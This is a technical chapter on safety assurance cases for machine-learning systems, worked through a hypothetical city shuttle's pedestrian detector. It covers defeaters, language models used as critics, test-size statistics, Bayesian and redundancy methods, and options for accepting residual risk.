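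Engineers can write each defeater as a clause beginning with "unless". The detector finds people in time, *unless* low sun hides them. This is a rebutting defeater, because it would make the claim false. The staged encounters show that the detector finds people, *unless* the actors walked more predictably than real pedestrians do. Goodenough calls this an undermining defeater, because it attacks the evidence. Finding people in time keeps them safe, *unless* the brakes respond late. This defeater attacks the reasoning. The engineers must answer each defeater, and a critic can challenge their answers in the same way. Eliminating nine doubts out of ten does not make the claim 90% certain, since the tenth may be the most serious.

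The software company BlackBerry QNX used other methods to prepare six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. It switched to the eliminative approach for its 2018 certification, even though all six earlier cases had satisfied the auditors. The company says the approach seems to make an assurance case "more honest", though it may not suit anyone trying to push an inadequate product through certification. This is one company's account of its own work.

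*Assurance 2.0* keeps the positive argument and adds a documented search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), much as engineers already keep a log of hazards. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* describes a scheme in which each defeater can have its own small argument that confirms or refutes it, and can have defeaters of its own. Reviewers can also write a "countercase", a full assurance case for the opposite conclusion. The top claim of the shuttle's countercase would be that the shuttle is not acceptably safe on the city loop. If the assessor found the case and the countercase about equally convincing, the evidence would not yet support a decision.

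The 2021 standard for Goal Structuring Notation includes a "dialectic" extension for diagramming such disputes. A reviewer can connect a counter-claim or contrary evidence to the part of the argument it challenges, and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. This puts the objection in the diagram instead of in a separate report that readers may miss. However, diagrams that include every objection and reply soon become hard to read.

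Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) found in *I came, I saw, I certified* that researchers use terms such as "doubt", "defeater" and "uncertainty" inconsistently. For example, having too few tests would count as an undercutting defeater in *Assurance 2.0*, but could count as an undermining one for Goodenough. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that existing techniques may miss some kinds of gap because of this inconsistency.

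### Counter-arguments at Waymo

Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language, without diagrams. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that this makes the case easier for employees to use and maintain. The tables have columns for context, argument and evidence, and Waymo added two more to combat confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. One is for the limitations of each argument, and the other is for alternatives to the chosen approach and the reasons for rejecting them.

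Safety case writers must also defend each acceptance criterion with two sub-claims, one that the criterion is reasonable and one that credible evidence shows the vehicles meet it. A shuttle maker using this format would have to justify the limit of 2 injuries per 10 million km before citing any tests. In the counter-argument column, the maker might note that a limit based on city-centre accidents would fit the loop better, but that it rejected this limit for being three times as lenient.

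At Waymo, the safety experts who lead the writing are independent of the people who developed the company's safety methods. The owners of those methods then check the descriptions for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work inside the company. Favarò and colleagues published the format but not the completed tables, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the counter-arguments are. A rejected alternative is also narrower than a defeater, because an author can explain why the company chose one test over another without considering that both might miss the same danger.

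### Defeater Cards

Engineers often record a defeater in a single line, which means little to someone who joins the project two years later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording doubts properly. They then turned the criteria into a one-page form organised by what, why, who, when, where and how, with space for the doubt's status and for comments.

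One of the two worked examples concerns a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument relied on several sensors to make up for each other's errors. According to the card, combining poorly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share. This problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, in conditions such as glare near the horizon. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This leaves a weakness, because the card also lists radar clutter as a cause, and moving the camera does nothing about that.

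Gohar and colleagues have published 12 more cards, from seven systems, but have not yet studied how other people use them. They warn of "defeater hacking", where a team fills in many cards for minor doubts but leaves out the serious ones, which can make a weak safety case look rigorous.

### A challenge to the target itself

Suppose the council has adopted the looser of its two targets. The top box in the shuttle's diagram now defines "acceptably safe" as at most 2 pedestrian injuries per 10 million km, the rate for human drivers. The detector missed nobody in 50,000 staged encounters, well within the limit of 1 miss in 10,000. A reviewer who checked only the evidence might approve the shuttle.

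This reviewer puts a black rectangle on the line between the top claim and the definition. The figure matches the national accident statistics, so it has no obvious flaws. It is less clear whether the figure suits the loop, and the reviewer writes down two doubts.

The first doubt concerns the baseline. If the shuttle were compared with attentive drivers on city-centre streets instead of the national average, it would be allowed 3 injuries per 10 million km. The council's limit is stricter, so correcting the baseline would not make the shuttle fail. The reviewer records this reason and dismisses the doubt.

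The second is that the limit counts all pedestrians together. Wheelchair users make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, but only 5 of the 50,000 staged encounters included one. A detector that misses one wheelchair user in ten would still have a 59% chance of finding all five. If it missed nobody else, its overall miss rate in service would be exactly 1 in 10,000. Over 500 million km, a fleet of these shuttles would injure 100 pedestrians, as many as the target allows, and all of them would be wheelchair users. On the earlier assumptions, human drivers would injure one wheelchair user over the same distance.

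In this scenario the top claim is true. Better evidence about the overall injury rate would only confirm it, because the fault is in the definition. The reviewer fills in a card:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The definition of "acceptably safe" sets no limit on harm to any one group of pedestrians |
| Why | Injuries to wheelchair users could rise a hundredfold. This assumes that the detector misses one in ten, which nobody has measured |
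| Who | A safety assessor. No wheelchair user has yet taken part in the review |
| When | Before approval, and again whenever the engineers retrain the detector |
| Where | The top claim, and therefore the whole argument beneath it |
| How | The council adds a criterion for wheelchair users, and the engineers test against it. Other small groups remain a concern |
| Status | Open until the council decides |

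The engineers object that anyone can divide pedestrians into ever smaller groups, and that a separate target for each would make approval impossible. The reviewer replies that a group needs its own target only where there is reason to expect worse performance, as there is for wheelchair users, because the training data contain very few wheelchairs. The engineers accept this narrower requirement, and the reviewer adds the exchange to the card so that nobody has to repeat it.

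The council then adds a second criterion, that the shuttles must injure wheelchair users no more often than human drivers do. Over 500 million km, the shuttles would need to brake for about 5,000 wheelchair users. If one miss in five causes an injury, the shuttles can fail to brake for at most 1 in 1,000 of them, and the engineers can show this with 95% confidence by staging 3,000 encounters without a miss. If wheelchair users have more trouble getting out of the way, so that four misses in five cause an injury, the limit becomes 1 in 4,000 and the test needs 12,000 encounters. Both tests are large, but far more practical than driving 1.5 billion km.

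The engineers could not have closed this gap alone. They can calculate a pass mark from a criterion, but the council has to decide whose safety the criterion protects.

### Language models as critics

Searching for defeaters by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested this on two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. One covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other covered a drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, without any description of the system, and asked for every defeater it could find.

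The model fully matched more than half of the human analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Many of the misses involved unstated assumptions. For example, one claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model had not. The reviewer who challenged the shuttle's target likewise questioned an assumption behind the claim.

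The model also produced five plausible new defeaters for the drone's battery. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched. The experiment measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not what share of its output was useful.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated 171 defeaters for the CERN case and for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the developers of each case confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each suggestion, finding each confirmed doubt or error takes about 40 minutes of reading, which is a small amount of time for a safety-critical system. The developers were judging criticism of their own work, so the true share of useful suggestions may be higher.

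These suggestions were difficult to judge. Two reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) later measured the reviewers' agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. In the cruise-control case, the reviewers gave the same score for the reason for concern on 42 of 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when most items get the same score, as they did here, but this is still poor agreement for experts reading the same short texts.

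Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, mainly on defeaters where the reviewers agreed, and tested it on those where they disagreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, for matching the human ratings overall. Against individual reviewers, the scores for flaws and reasons fell to between 0.43 and 0.69, and kappa was between −0.09 and 0.34. The program may be more consistent than two people, but it gave nearly every defeater the top mark, so it is little help in finding the quarter worth acting on.

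These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and current models would probably miss fewer defeaters. Better models would not settle the disagreement between human reviewers, though, and developers would still need people to decide which doubts matter. Models may also help reviewers uncover an argument before they assess it, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes often requires "industrial archaeology".

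### Bias among authors and reviewers

Much of the evidence on confirmation bias comes from ordinary software work rather than safety cases. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier studies, reports that testers tend to run more tests that confirm a program works as expected than tests that could make it fail. When professionals search documentation, they tend to look only in familiar places. The shuttle's engineers could easily do both, for instance by staging most encounters in good light, where they expect the detector to work.

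Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the aim is to reach a particular conclusion. They recommend appointing opponents whose goal is to find gaps. Two opponents could each take one branch of the argument and then criticise each other's work, as reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

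The timing of the search for gaps also matters. *Assurance 2.0* describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally and near the end. By then the shuttle's engineers may have bought the cameras and announced an opening date. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools would. In his method, engineers look during development for ways the system may be unsafe.

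Published safety arguments seldom include defeaters, which are doubts about whether the argument holds. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of literature and often found partial assurance cases that mentioned none. The taxonomy is based on six safety arguments, including some of the researchers' own. Reviewers can use its seven broad categories as prompts, but six arguments are a small basis for a list of everything that can go wrong.

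### Whether a search can be complete

None of these methods can show that no gap remains. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that engineers who use eliminative argumentation may still miss relevant defeaters. If they claim to have found every defeater, a critic can ask for evidence of that, and then for evidence about that evidence. Burton and Herd borrow the phrase "uncertainty escalator" for a similar regress in judging probabilities.

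Assurance 2.0 calls for "indefeasible" confidence, which means the engineers must have searched so thoroughly that no new information would change their conclusion. This standard gives them a reason to keep looking after they have found enough evidence in favour. But they cannot confirm from their own records that they have met it, because those records don't include doubts nobody has thought of.

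Hawkins and colleagues propose a more practical rule for when to stop looking for deficits. Engineers should identify deficits as completely as is practicable, and the effort they put into each one should reflect the risk it poses. Much as with ALARP, they then have to justify stopping, but they do not have to prove that no deficits remain.

A city can still learn from how much its reviewers' findings overlap. If two reviewers work separately and find mostly different defeaters, many more probably remain. Finding the same ones may mean that few are left or that the reviewers share a blind spot. The risk of a shared blind spot is a good reason to choose reviewers with different knowledge. A market trader might quickly mention racks of clothes, and a wheelchair user might notice that the staged encounters included hardly any wheelchairs.

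Some gaps appear only after approval. Delivery robots that arrive on the loop the following spring, for example, were not there during the review. Gohar and colleagues therefore want each card to name the events that should make engineers reexamine a doubt. The shuttle's engineers might list a new kind of vehicle on the loop, a software update or a change of route, and assign someone at the operator to watch for them.

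## Measuring the uncertainty that the evidence leaves

The search for defeaters gives the council a list of doubts about the shuttle, but it does not show how much the detector's true miss rate may differ from the measured one. Engineers can calculate part of that error, but the rest depends on judgement, and researchers disagree about how far judgements can be turned into numbers.

### The numerical assurance gap

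In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd define the assurance gap as the unknown difference between two failure rates:

estimated rate = failed tests / all tests

actual rate = sum over all inputs of (frequency in service × failure)

"Failure" is 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate counts every test equally, but the actual rate gives more weight to inputs that occur more often in service.

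The probability that software fails describes how often a remaining fault becomes active, as Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. A program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so for the shuttle, this probability depends on which people and lighting conditions the detector encounters on the street.

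The two rates can differ because the sample is small, because the mix of test conditions does not match the mix on the street, or because the tests record the wrong result. A statistical confidence bound covers only the first reason. In the earlier example where the tests included too little low sun, more tests with the same mix would make the estimate settle at 0.5 misses per 100,000 encounters, while the actual rate would be 20 per 100,000. The engineers would grow more confident in a figure that was 40 times too low.

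### Tests without a failure

Suppose the detector misses a share p of the people it meets, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it misses nobody in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want enough encounters that a detector at the limit would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system completes n encounters without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 3/n. Meeting the looser pass mark of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and meeting the stricter one of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. In ISO 21448's equivalent formula for road tests, the required distance is −ln(α) divided by the tolerable rate per kilometre, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is not good enough.

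If only injuries counted as evidence, the engineers would need 15 million km of injury-free driving for the looser target and 150 million km for the stricter one. A published calculation for a German crash benchmark gives 11.6 million km, so the shuttle's figures are not unusual.

The engineers cut the testing needed by a factor of five by counting misses instead of injuries, assuming that one miss in five injures somebody. Even so, 30,000 natural encounters would take 3 million km of driving, at 100 km each. Staging the encounters reduces the work further, and by more. At 100 staged encounters a day, the looser pass mark takes 300 days of testing and the stricter one more than eight years. These reductions assume that the one-in-five figure is right and that staged encounters resemble real ones, neither of which road testing would need to assume.

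The shortest test allows no misses, but it rejects many good detectors. Engineers can allow a few misses if they plan a longer test.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing with half the allowed miss rate | Chance of passing with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |

A detector twice as good as it needs to be would therefore fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. The engineers must choose a row before they start. Betschinske and colleagues point out that extending this kind of test after a failure raises the chance of passing a bad system above the stated 5%. If the detector misses once in a test that allows no misses, the engineers may have to change it and start the test again.

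### Discounting a test result for doubts

The 3/n bound takes the labels and the choice of test images for granted. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to include doubts about them. This is a way of calculating with opinions that are partly uncertain. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are:

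b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty shrinks as tests accumulate. The best estimate of the success rate is b + u/2, because the method splits the uncommitted part, u, evenly between success and failure.

If the engineers only partly trust the data behind an opinion, they multiply b and d by their degree of trust and add the amount removed to u. Doubting the data leaves less reason to believe either that the detector is good or that it is bad, so the doubt is not evidence against the detector.

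Herd and Burton tried this on a neural network that recognises German traffic signs. They looked at construction signs, which a motorway autopilot would need to notice to return control to the driver. The network found 470 of 480, or about 98%. The 95% interval, accounting only for sample size, was 95.6% to 99.1%. When they also discounted for errors in the network's confidence scores, the lower end fell to 94%. They then tried different values for coverage, the share of relevant combinations of conditions that the test data include. At 99% coverage the lower end was 91%, and at 90% coverage it was 70%.

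The method can also overturn the result of a much larger test. Suppose the shuttle's detector must find a person in at least 98% of single images, and it succeeds on 39,800 of 40,000, or 99.5%. A check of the labels suggests that about 0.5% are wrong, so the engineers give the labels a trust of 0.995. The reviewers judge that the images represent the loop well but not perfectly, so they give the images' representativeness a trust of 0.99.

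| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Discounted for labels | 0.98998 | 0.00497 | 0.00505 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Discounted for representativeness | 0.98008 | 0.00493 | 0.01500 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

In the first discount, the engineers multiply belief by 0.995, which gives 0.98998, and uncertainty rises to 0.00505. Adding half of that uncertainty to the belief gives a new estimate of 99.25%. The second discount works the same way with 0.99 and gives an estimate of 98.76%, which still meets the target, but the lower end of the interval no longer does.

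The interval widens so much because the method converts uncertainty back into an equivalent number of tests. About 131 tests would leave an uncertainty of 0.015, so the interval is as wide as if the engineers had run 131 tests instead of 40,000. This is harsh, because even if the whole uncommitted share turned out to be failures, the detector would succeed on 98.01% of images and just meet the target. The lower end of 96.3% therefore depends heavily on the convention of adding 2 in the formulas.

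The verdict also depends on how much the reviewers trust the images. If they had set that trust at 0.999 instead of 0.99, the lower end would have been about 98.0%, right at the target. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check how well such distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Until they do, the method is more useful for identifying which doubt matters most than for deciding whether a detector passes. Here the doubt about representativeness matters more, and another 40,000 tests of the same kind would hardly change the result.

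### Combining tests with safeguards in operation

Kläs and colleagues add up probabilities rather than using degrees of trust, and assume the worst where they have no data. In their example, a component that tells a vehicle in Germany whether there is a stop sign must not wrongly report, without warning, that there is none in more than 0.2% of cases. They demand 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit, so it must miss the sign in fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images with stop signs, rather than the 200 that 0.2% would allow.

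They then adjust the failure rate that the test has to demonstrate.

| Evidence added | Assumption | Highest failure rate the test may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | The vehicle is always used where intended | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | It happens in 0.05% of cases, and the component always fails | 0.15% |
| Warnings about doubtful outputs | They catch at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
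| A location check | It catches 49.5% of use outside the intended conditions | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels | 0.1% of labels are wrong, and each hides a failure | 0.15% |

The warnings and the location check allow a weaker test result, while the other two adjustments require a stronger one. Leaving out those safeguards might lead an engineer to reject a usable component, and leaving out the labels might lead them to accept a dangerous one.

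The figure for the warnings comes from test data in which the safeguard would have caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. Because the sample is small, Kläs and colleagues use a figure of only 30%. That figure holds only if failures in service resemble those in the test. If a new sign design led the network to make confident mistakes, the safeguard might catch hardly any of them. The vehicle must also be able to do something safe after a warning. A car can ask its driver to take over, but the shuttle would have to slow down or stop.

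The estimate for use outside the intended conditions relies partly on expert judgments about matters such as how often vehicles cross the border and how often the authorities redesign signs. Kläs and colleagues would include a GPS check in the calculation because engineers can estimate how often it works. They also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but would leave them out of the calculation because nobody has a representative collection of unfamiliar inputs to test them on.

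Treating labels this cautiously would also block the shuttle's argument. If 1 label in 1,000 were wrong and each wrong label hid a miss, the possible miss rate would be ten times the looser pass mark even if the engineers counted no failures. They would need much more accurate labels, or staged encounters in which they already know that a person was in the way.

### Ways to need less data

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. They judged that all had significant shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Each method reduces testing by adding an assumption, so the useful comparison is between the amount of testing saved and the assumption required.

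**Counting precursors.** Engineers can count a more frequent event that sometimes leads to the dangerous one. Betschinske and colleagues describe this for emergency braking systems, which wrongly predict collisions more often than they brake needlessly. The shuttle may make at most one needless hard stop per 20,000 km. To show this directly, engineers would have to drive it 60,000 km without such a stop. If at most 1 false prediction in 200 leads to a hard stop, the shuttle can make up to one false prediction per 100 km. If it actually makes one per 150 km, engineers need about 3,000 km of driving to show that it meets this limit.

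Establishing the figure of 1 in 200 is difficult because it takes about 600 false predictions without a hard stop. Collecting that many would require about 90,000 km of driving, which is more than the original test. The engineers could instead feed recordings from older vehicles into the new software, but they would have to show that those recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new shuttle's sensors. Betschinske and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

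Some reliability models are based on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. Engineers estimate a failure rate for each kind of input and weight it by that frequency. *Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* includes this modelling in a wider safety argument that breaks system targets down into component requirements.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers stage 48,000 encounters in ordinary light and 3,000 in low sun, without a miss. The 95% upper bounds on the miss rate are 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 1,000. If 4% of encounters happen in low sun, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is 0.96/16,000 + 0.04/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Because both separate bounds have to hold at once, the confidence in the overall bound is only guaranteed to be 90%.

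This takes more tests than the 30,000 for a single representative sample, but the engineers can reuse the results later. If the city opens a second loop where low sun accounts for 10% of encounters, they can recalculate the total without a new test. The new total is about 1.6 in 10,000, so they would need more evidence for that loop.

The method assumes that the frequencies are right and that the detector performs similarly on all inputs of one kind. But a network can react differently to two images that look the same to a person. Racks of clothes may be rare in the staged encounters in ordinary light but common on market days. The profile would not show this difference unless somebody had made encounters with racks a separate kind.

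Bayesian methods combine test results with engineers' prior beliefs, so good earlier evidence reduces the number of tests needed. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor instead commits to one limited statement, and the analyst assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it.

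For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, from the design and earlier trials, that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable distribution puts that 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000. After n encounters without a miss, the odds that the detector meets the limit are approximately:

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.00009 × n)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 8,300 encounters instead of 30,000. If the assessor had started only 50% sure, the engineers would need almost 33,000, so nearly all the saving comes from the prior belief. "Conservative" describes only how the analyst fills in the missing details, and the city is still at risk if the assessor was too confident at the start. For example, an assessor might base the 90% on an older detector that turned out well, even though the new one learned from different data.

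Hydrologists use **extreme value theory**, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. Engineers can use it to estimate how often collisions will occur from data on near misses. They choose a threshold, fit a curve to the cases beyond it, and extend the curve to the point where a collision would occur.

Suppose the shuttle stops less than 2 m from a person in 1 encounter in 100, and in those cases falls short of 2 m by 0.3 m on average. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one reaches the full 2 m, meaning a collision, is e^(−2/0.3), or about 1 in 790. The forecast is then 1.3 collisions per 100,000 encounters. With the same average shortfall but a heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.2 instead of 0), the forecast is 7.4. A few hundred near misses may not be enough to tell the two distributions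 apart.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for late braking on a wet street, but not for the man behind the rack of clothes. A shuttle that never detects him would not brake at all, so extrapolating from late stops would miss this kind of failure.

### Redundancy and Bayesian networks at BMW

A carmaker can also design the vehicle so that it needs less testing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without requiring the driver to watch the road. Its examples use simplified numbers, so the savings below illustrate the method and are not measurements of the product.

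Their first example has a camera, a radar and a lidar. The vehicle brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid treating "no failures so far" as "never fails", Werling and colleagues add one failure and two trials to each count, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vehicle fails to brake only if at least two sensors fail together:

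p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Someone who tested the whole vehicle without looking inside would need about 100,000 successful stops to estimate the same failure rate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. But that rate is a best estimate, not a 95% bound like 3/n. Even 100,000 stops without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000.

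The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. If this caused a joint failure in 1 in 5,000 encounters, the vehicle would fail about 19 times as often as estimated, yet there would be an 82% chance of seeing no joint failure in 1,000 encounters. Betschinske and colleagues add that outsiders can hardly check for shared weaknesses, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure.

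BMW's engineers try to reduce shared failures by using different types of sensor and training each neural network on separate data. They then model the remaining dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its causes. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. An engineer who treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate how often they occur together.

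The engineers run planned experiments to decide which influences belong in the diagram. In one example with artificial data, 100 trials that changed one factor at a time did not reveal that an obstacle's orientation affected detection. A separate design with 96 trials that combined the factors revealed this effect and an interaction between orientation and speed. The engineers can save the sensor recordings and run new software on them, so they don't have to repeat every track test after an update.

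Finally, engineers draw many random situations from the network and calculate the outcome of each. For a vehicle partly blocking the lane, 100,000 simulated cases gave a 0.0056% chance of an injury at the second of three severity levels or higher. The situation arises about once every 50 hours, so the rate was 1.1 injuries per million hours. This was about ten times the total permitted risk, so the engineers in the example had to improve the design. A model that can reveal excessive risk before launch is more useful than one that can only confirm an approval.

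The network's main weakness is any dependency missing from its diagram. For example, if market days bring both racks of clothes and glare from wet paving, and the diagram omits this link, simulating more cases will make the network's estimate more precise but still wrong.

### Can the whole argument have a number?

Herd and Burton review several ways to calculate confidence in a complete safety argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use the share of doubts that have been eliminated, which is not a probability and so cannot be combined with measured failure rates. Other researchers assign belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim, then combine these values up to the top-level claim. Others use Bayesian networks, sometimes translating verbal grades from "very low" to "very high" into ranges of probability.

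Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, build the calculation into the structure of the argument. They ask how likely it is that the assumptions hold, that the system meets its requirements if they do, and that it still meets them if they don't. In plain probabilities, the combination is:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(they fail) × P(safe if they fail)

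Herd and colleagues use subjective opinions instead of plain probabilities, so that the result also shows how uncertain it is. For the shuttle, suppose the assumptions about weather and cameras hold in 99% of encounters, and in those the detector misses 1 person in 10,000. When the assumptions do not hold, the shuttle fails to stop safely in 10% of encounters. The total failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 failures occur when the assumptions do not hold.

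A strong argument for such a calculation is that a small doubt about the reasoning can matter more than the claimed failure rate. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is unsound, and the rate would then be 1 in 100, the expected rate is about 2 in 10,000. An assessor who puts no number on the doubt may in effect treat it as zero.

The objection is that somebody has to supply the inputs, and Burton and Herd note that confidence scores are themselves uncertain and subjective. They also quote Dow's condition that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known. The shuttle's engineers can meet this condition for a sensor that either detects a person or does not, but not for the claim that the hazard list is complete, because they do not know what might be missing.

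How the inputs combine is also uncertain. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, confidence in the whole argument is about 60%. If they all have the same cause, such as a poor understanding of the street, it could be as high as 95%. Reviewers rarely have data on how the doubts are related, so one could report 60% and another 95% without disagreeing about any single claim. A developer who wanted approval could choose the assumption that gives the higher figure.

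Numbers for a whole argument are therefore a poor basis for a pass mark but useful for comparing possible improvements. Burton and Herd themselves conclude that engineers need both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument. In the shuttle's calculation, even a detector that missed nobody under the stated assumptions would leave a failure rate of 10 in 10,000, ten times the looser pass mark. That holds for a wide range of guesses about the other inputs. The engineers should stop staging encounters in good weather and work on what the shuttle does when a camera is dirty or the rain is heavier than planned.

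## Deciding whether the remaining risk can be accepted

Suppose the council decides that the shuttle must be ten times safer than human drivers, so the detector may miss at most 1 person in 100,000. The 50,000 staged encounters without a miss show only that its miss rate is no higher than 6 in 100,000. The engineers could stage another 250,000 encounters, but at 100 a day this would take almost seven years. They could instead change the shuttle, or the conditions it runs under, until the evidence they already have is enough.

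### Ways to close or bound the gap

Burton and McDermid describe three choices for regulators when no existing standard fits a system. They can restrict what the system does or where it operates, so that existing standards are enough to assess it. They can accept other measures if the manufacturer makes a good case that these leave an equivalent level of risk. Or they can prohibit the system. Some regulators outside road transport started from prohibition, but Burton and McDermid see a growing move towards more flexible approaches.

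For the shuttle, these choices lead to six options, which the city can combine.

| Option | Example from the shuttle | What the engineers would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operational design domain | A lower speed limit, or no service in low sun | The shuttle stays within the new limits, and these reduce the risk enough |
| Simplify the task | A fenced lane with a few marked crossings | The shuttle has to brake for a person at most once per 600 km |
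| Add independent protection | A laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any object | The scanner catches 5 in 6 of the people the detector misses |
| Set a provisional target with a margin | A looser injury limit for the first year | The shuttle meets the looser limit with room to spare |
| Release in stages | One shuttle, with a cap on its distance | Staff would notice a problem before the next stage |
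| Refuse release | Human drivers continue to serve the loop | Nothing |

A restriction works only if the shuttle can detect when it applies. Engineers can calculate the height of the sun from the date and time, so a ban on driving when the sun is low is easy to enforce. A ban on driving in fog is harder to enforce, because the shuttle would have to detect the fog with the cameras that fog impairs. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (2025) proposed that manufacturers certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the declared domain.

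Simplifying the task reduces what Burton and McDermid call systematic task complexity, meaning how hard it is to model everything that matters about a function and its surroundings. They think a system that reads traffic signs and warns about speed limits is easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. Similarly, with a fenced lane, a system would have to detect whether anything has entered the lane instead of predicting which pedestrians might step out.

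The engineers cannot yet measure how often the laser scanner picks up people the detector misses, because the detector missed nobody in the staged encounters. They would have to provoke misses, for instance with racks of clothes or a dirty camera.

Burton and McDermid also point out that if engineers can specify when a monitor should intervene, they could have built the main system to cope with those situations. A monitor therefore adds most when it relies on a fundamentally different model from the main system's. The scanner does, because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. A remote supervisor who sees only what the detector reports is still relying on the detector's model, and would overlook the same people.

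### A slower shuttle

Suppose the engineers lower the shuttle's speed limit from 30 to 10 km/h, and a miss then injures someone 1 time in 50 instead of 1 time in 5. The tolerable miss rate under the stricter target becomes:

0.00000002 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 1 in 10,000

The detector's upper bound of 6 in 100,000 is within this limit, so the shuttle would meet the stricter target without another test of the detector, provided the engineers can support the figure of 0.02.

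The engineers could split that figure into the share of people missed by the detector who fail to get clear, and the share of those who are injured. At 30 km/h, these shares might be 4 in 10 and 5 in 10. At 10 km/h, they might be 2 in 10 and 1 in 10. The engineers could estimate the first share by watching how people react to a slow shuttle with a safety driver, and the second with crash-test dummies.

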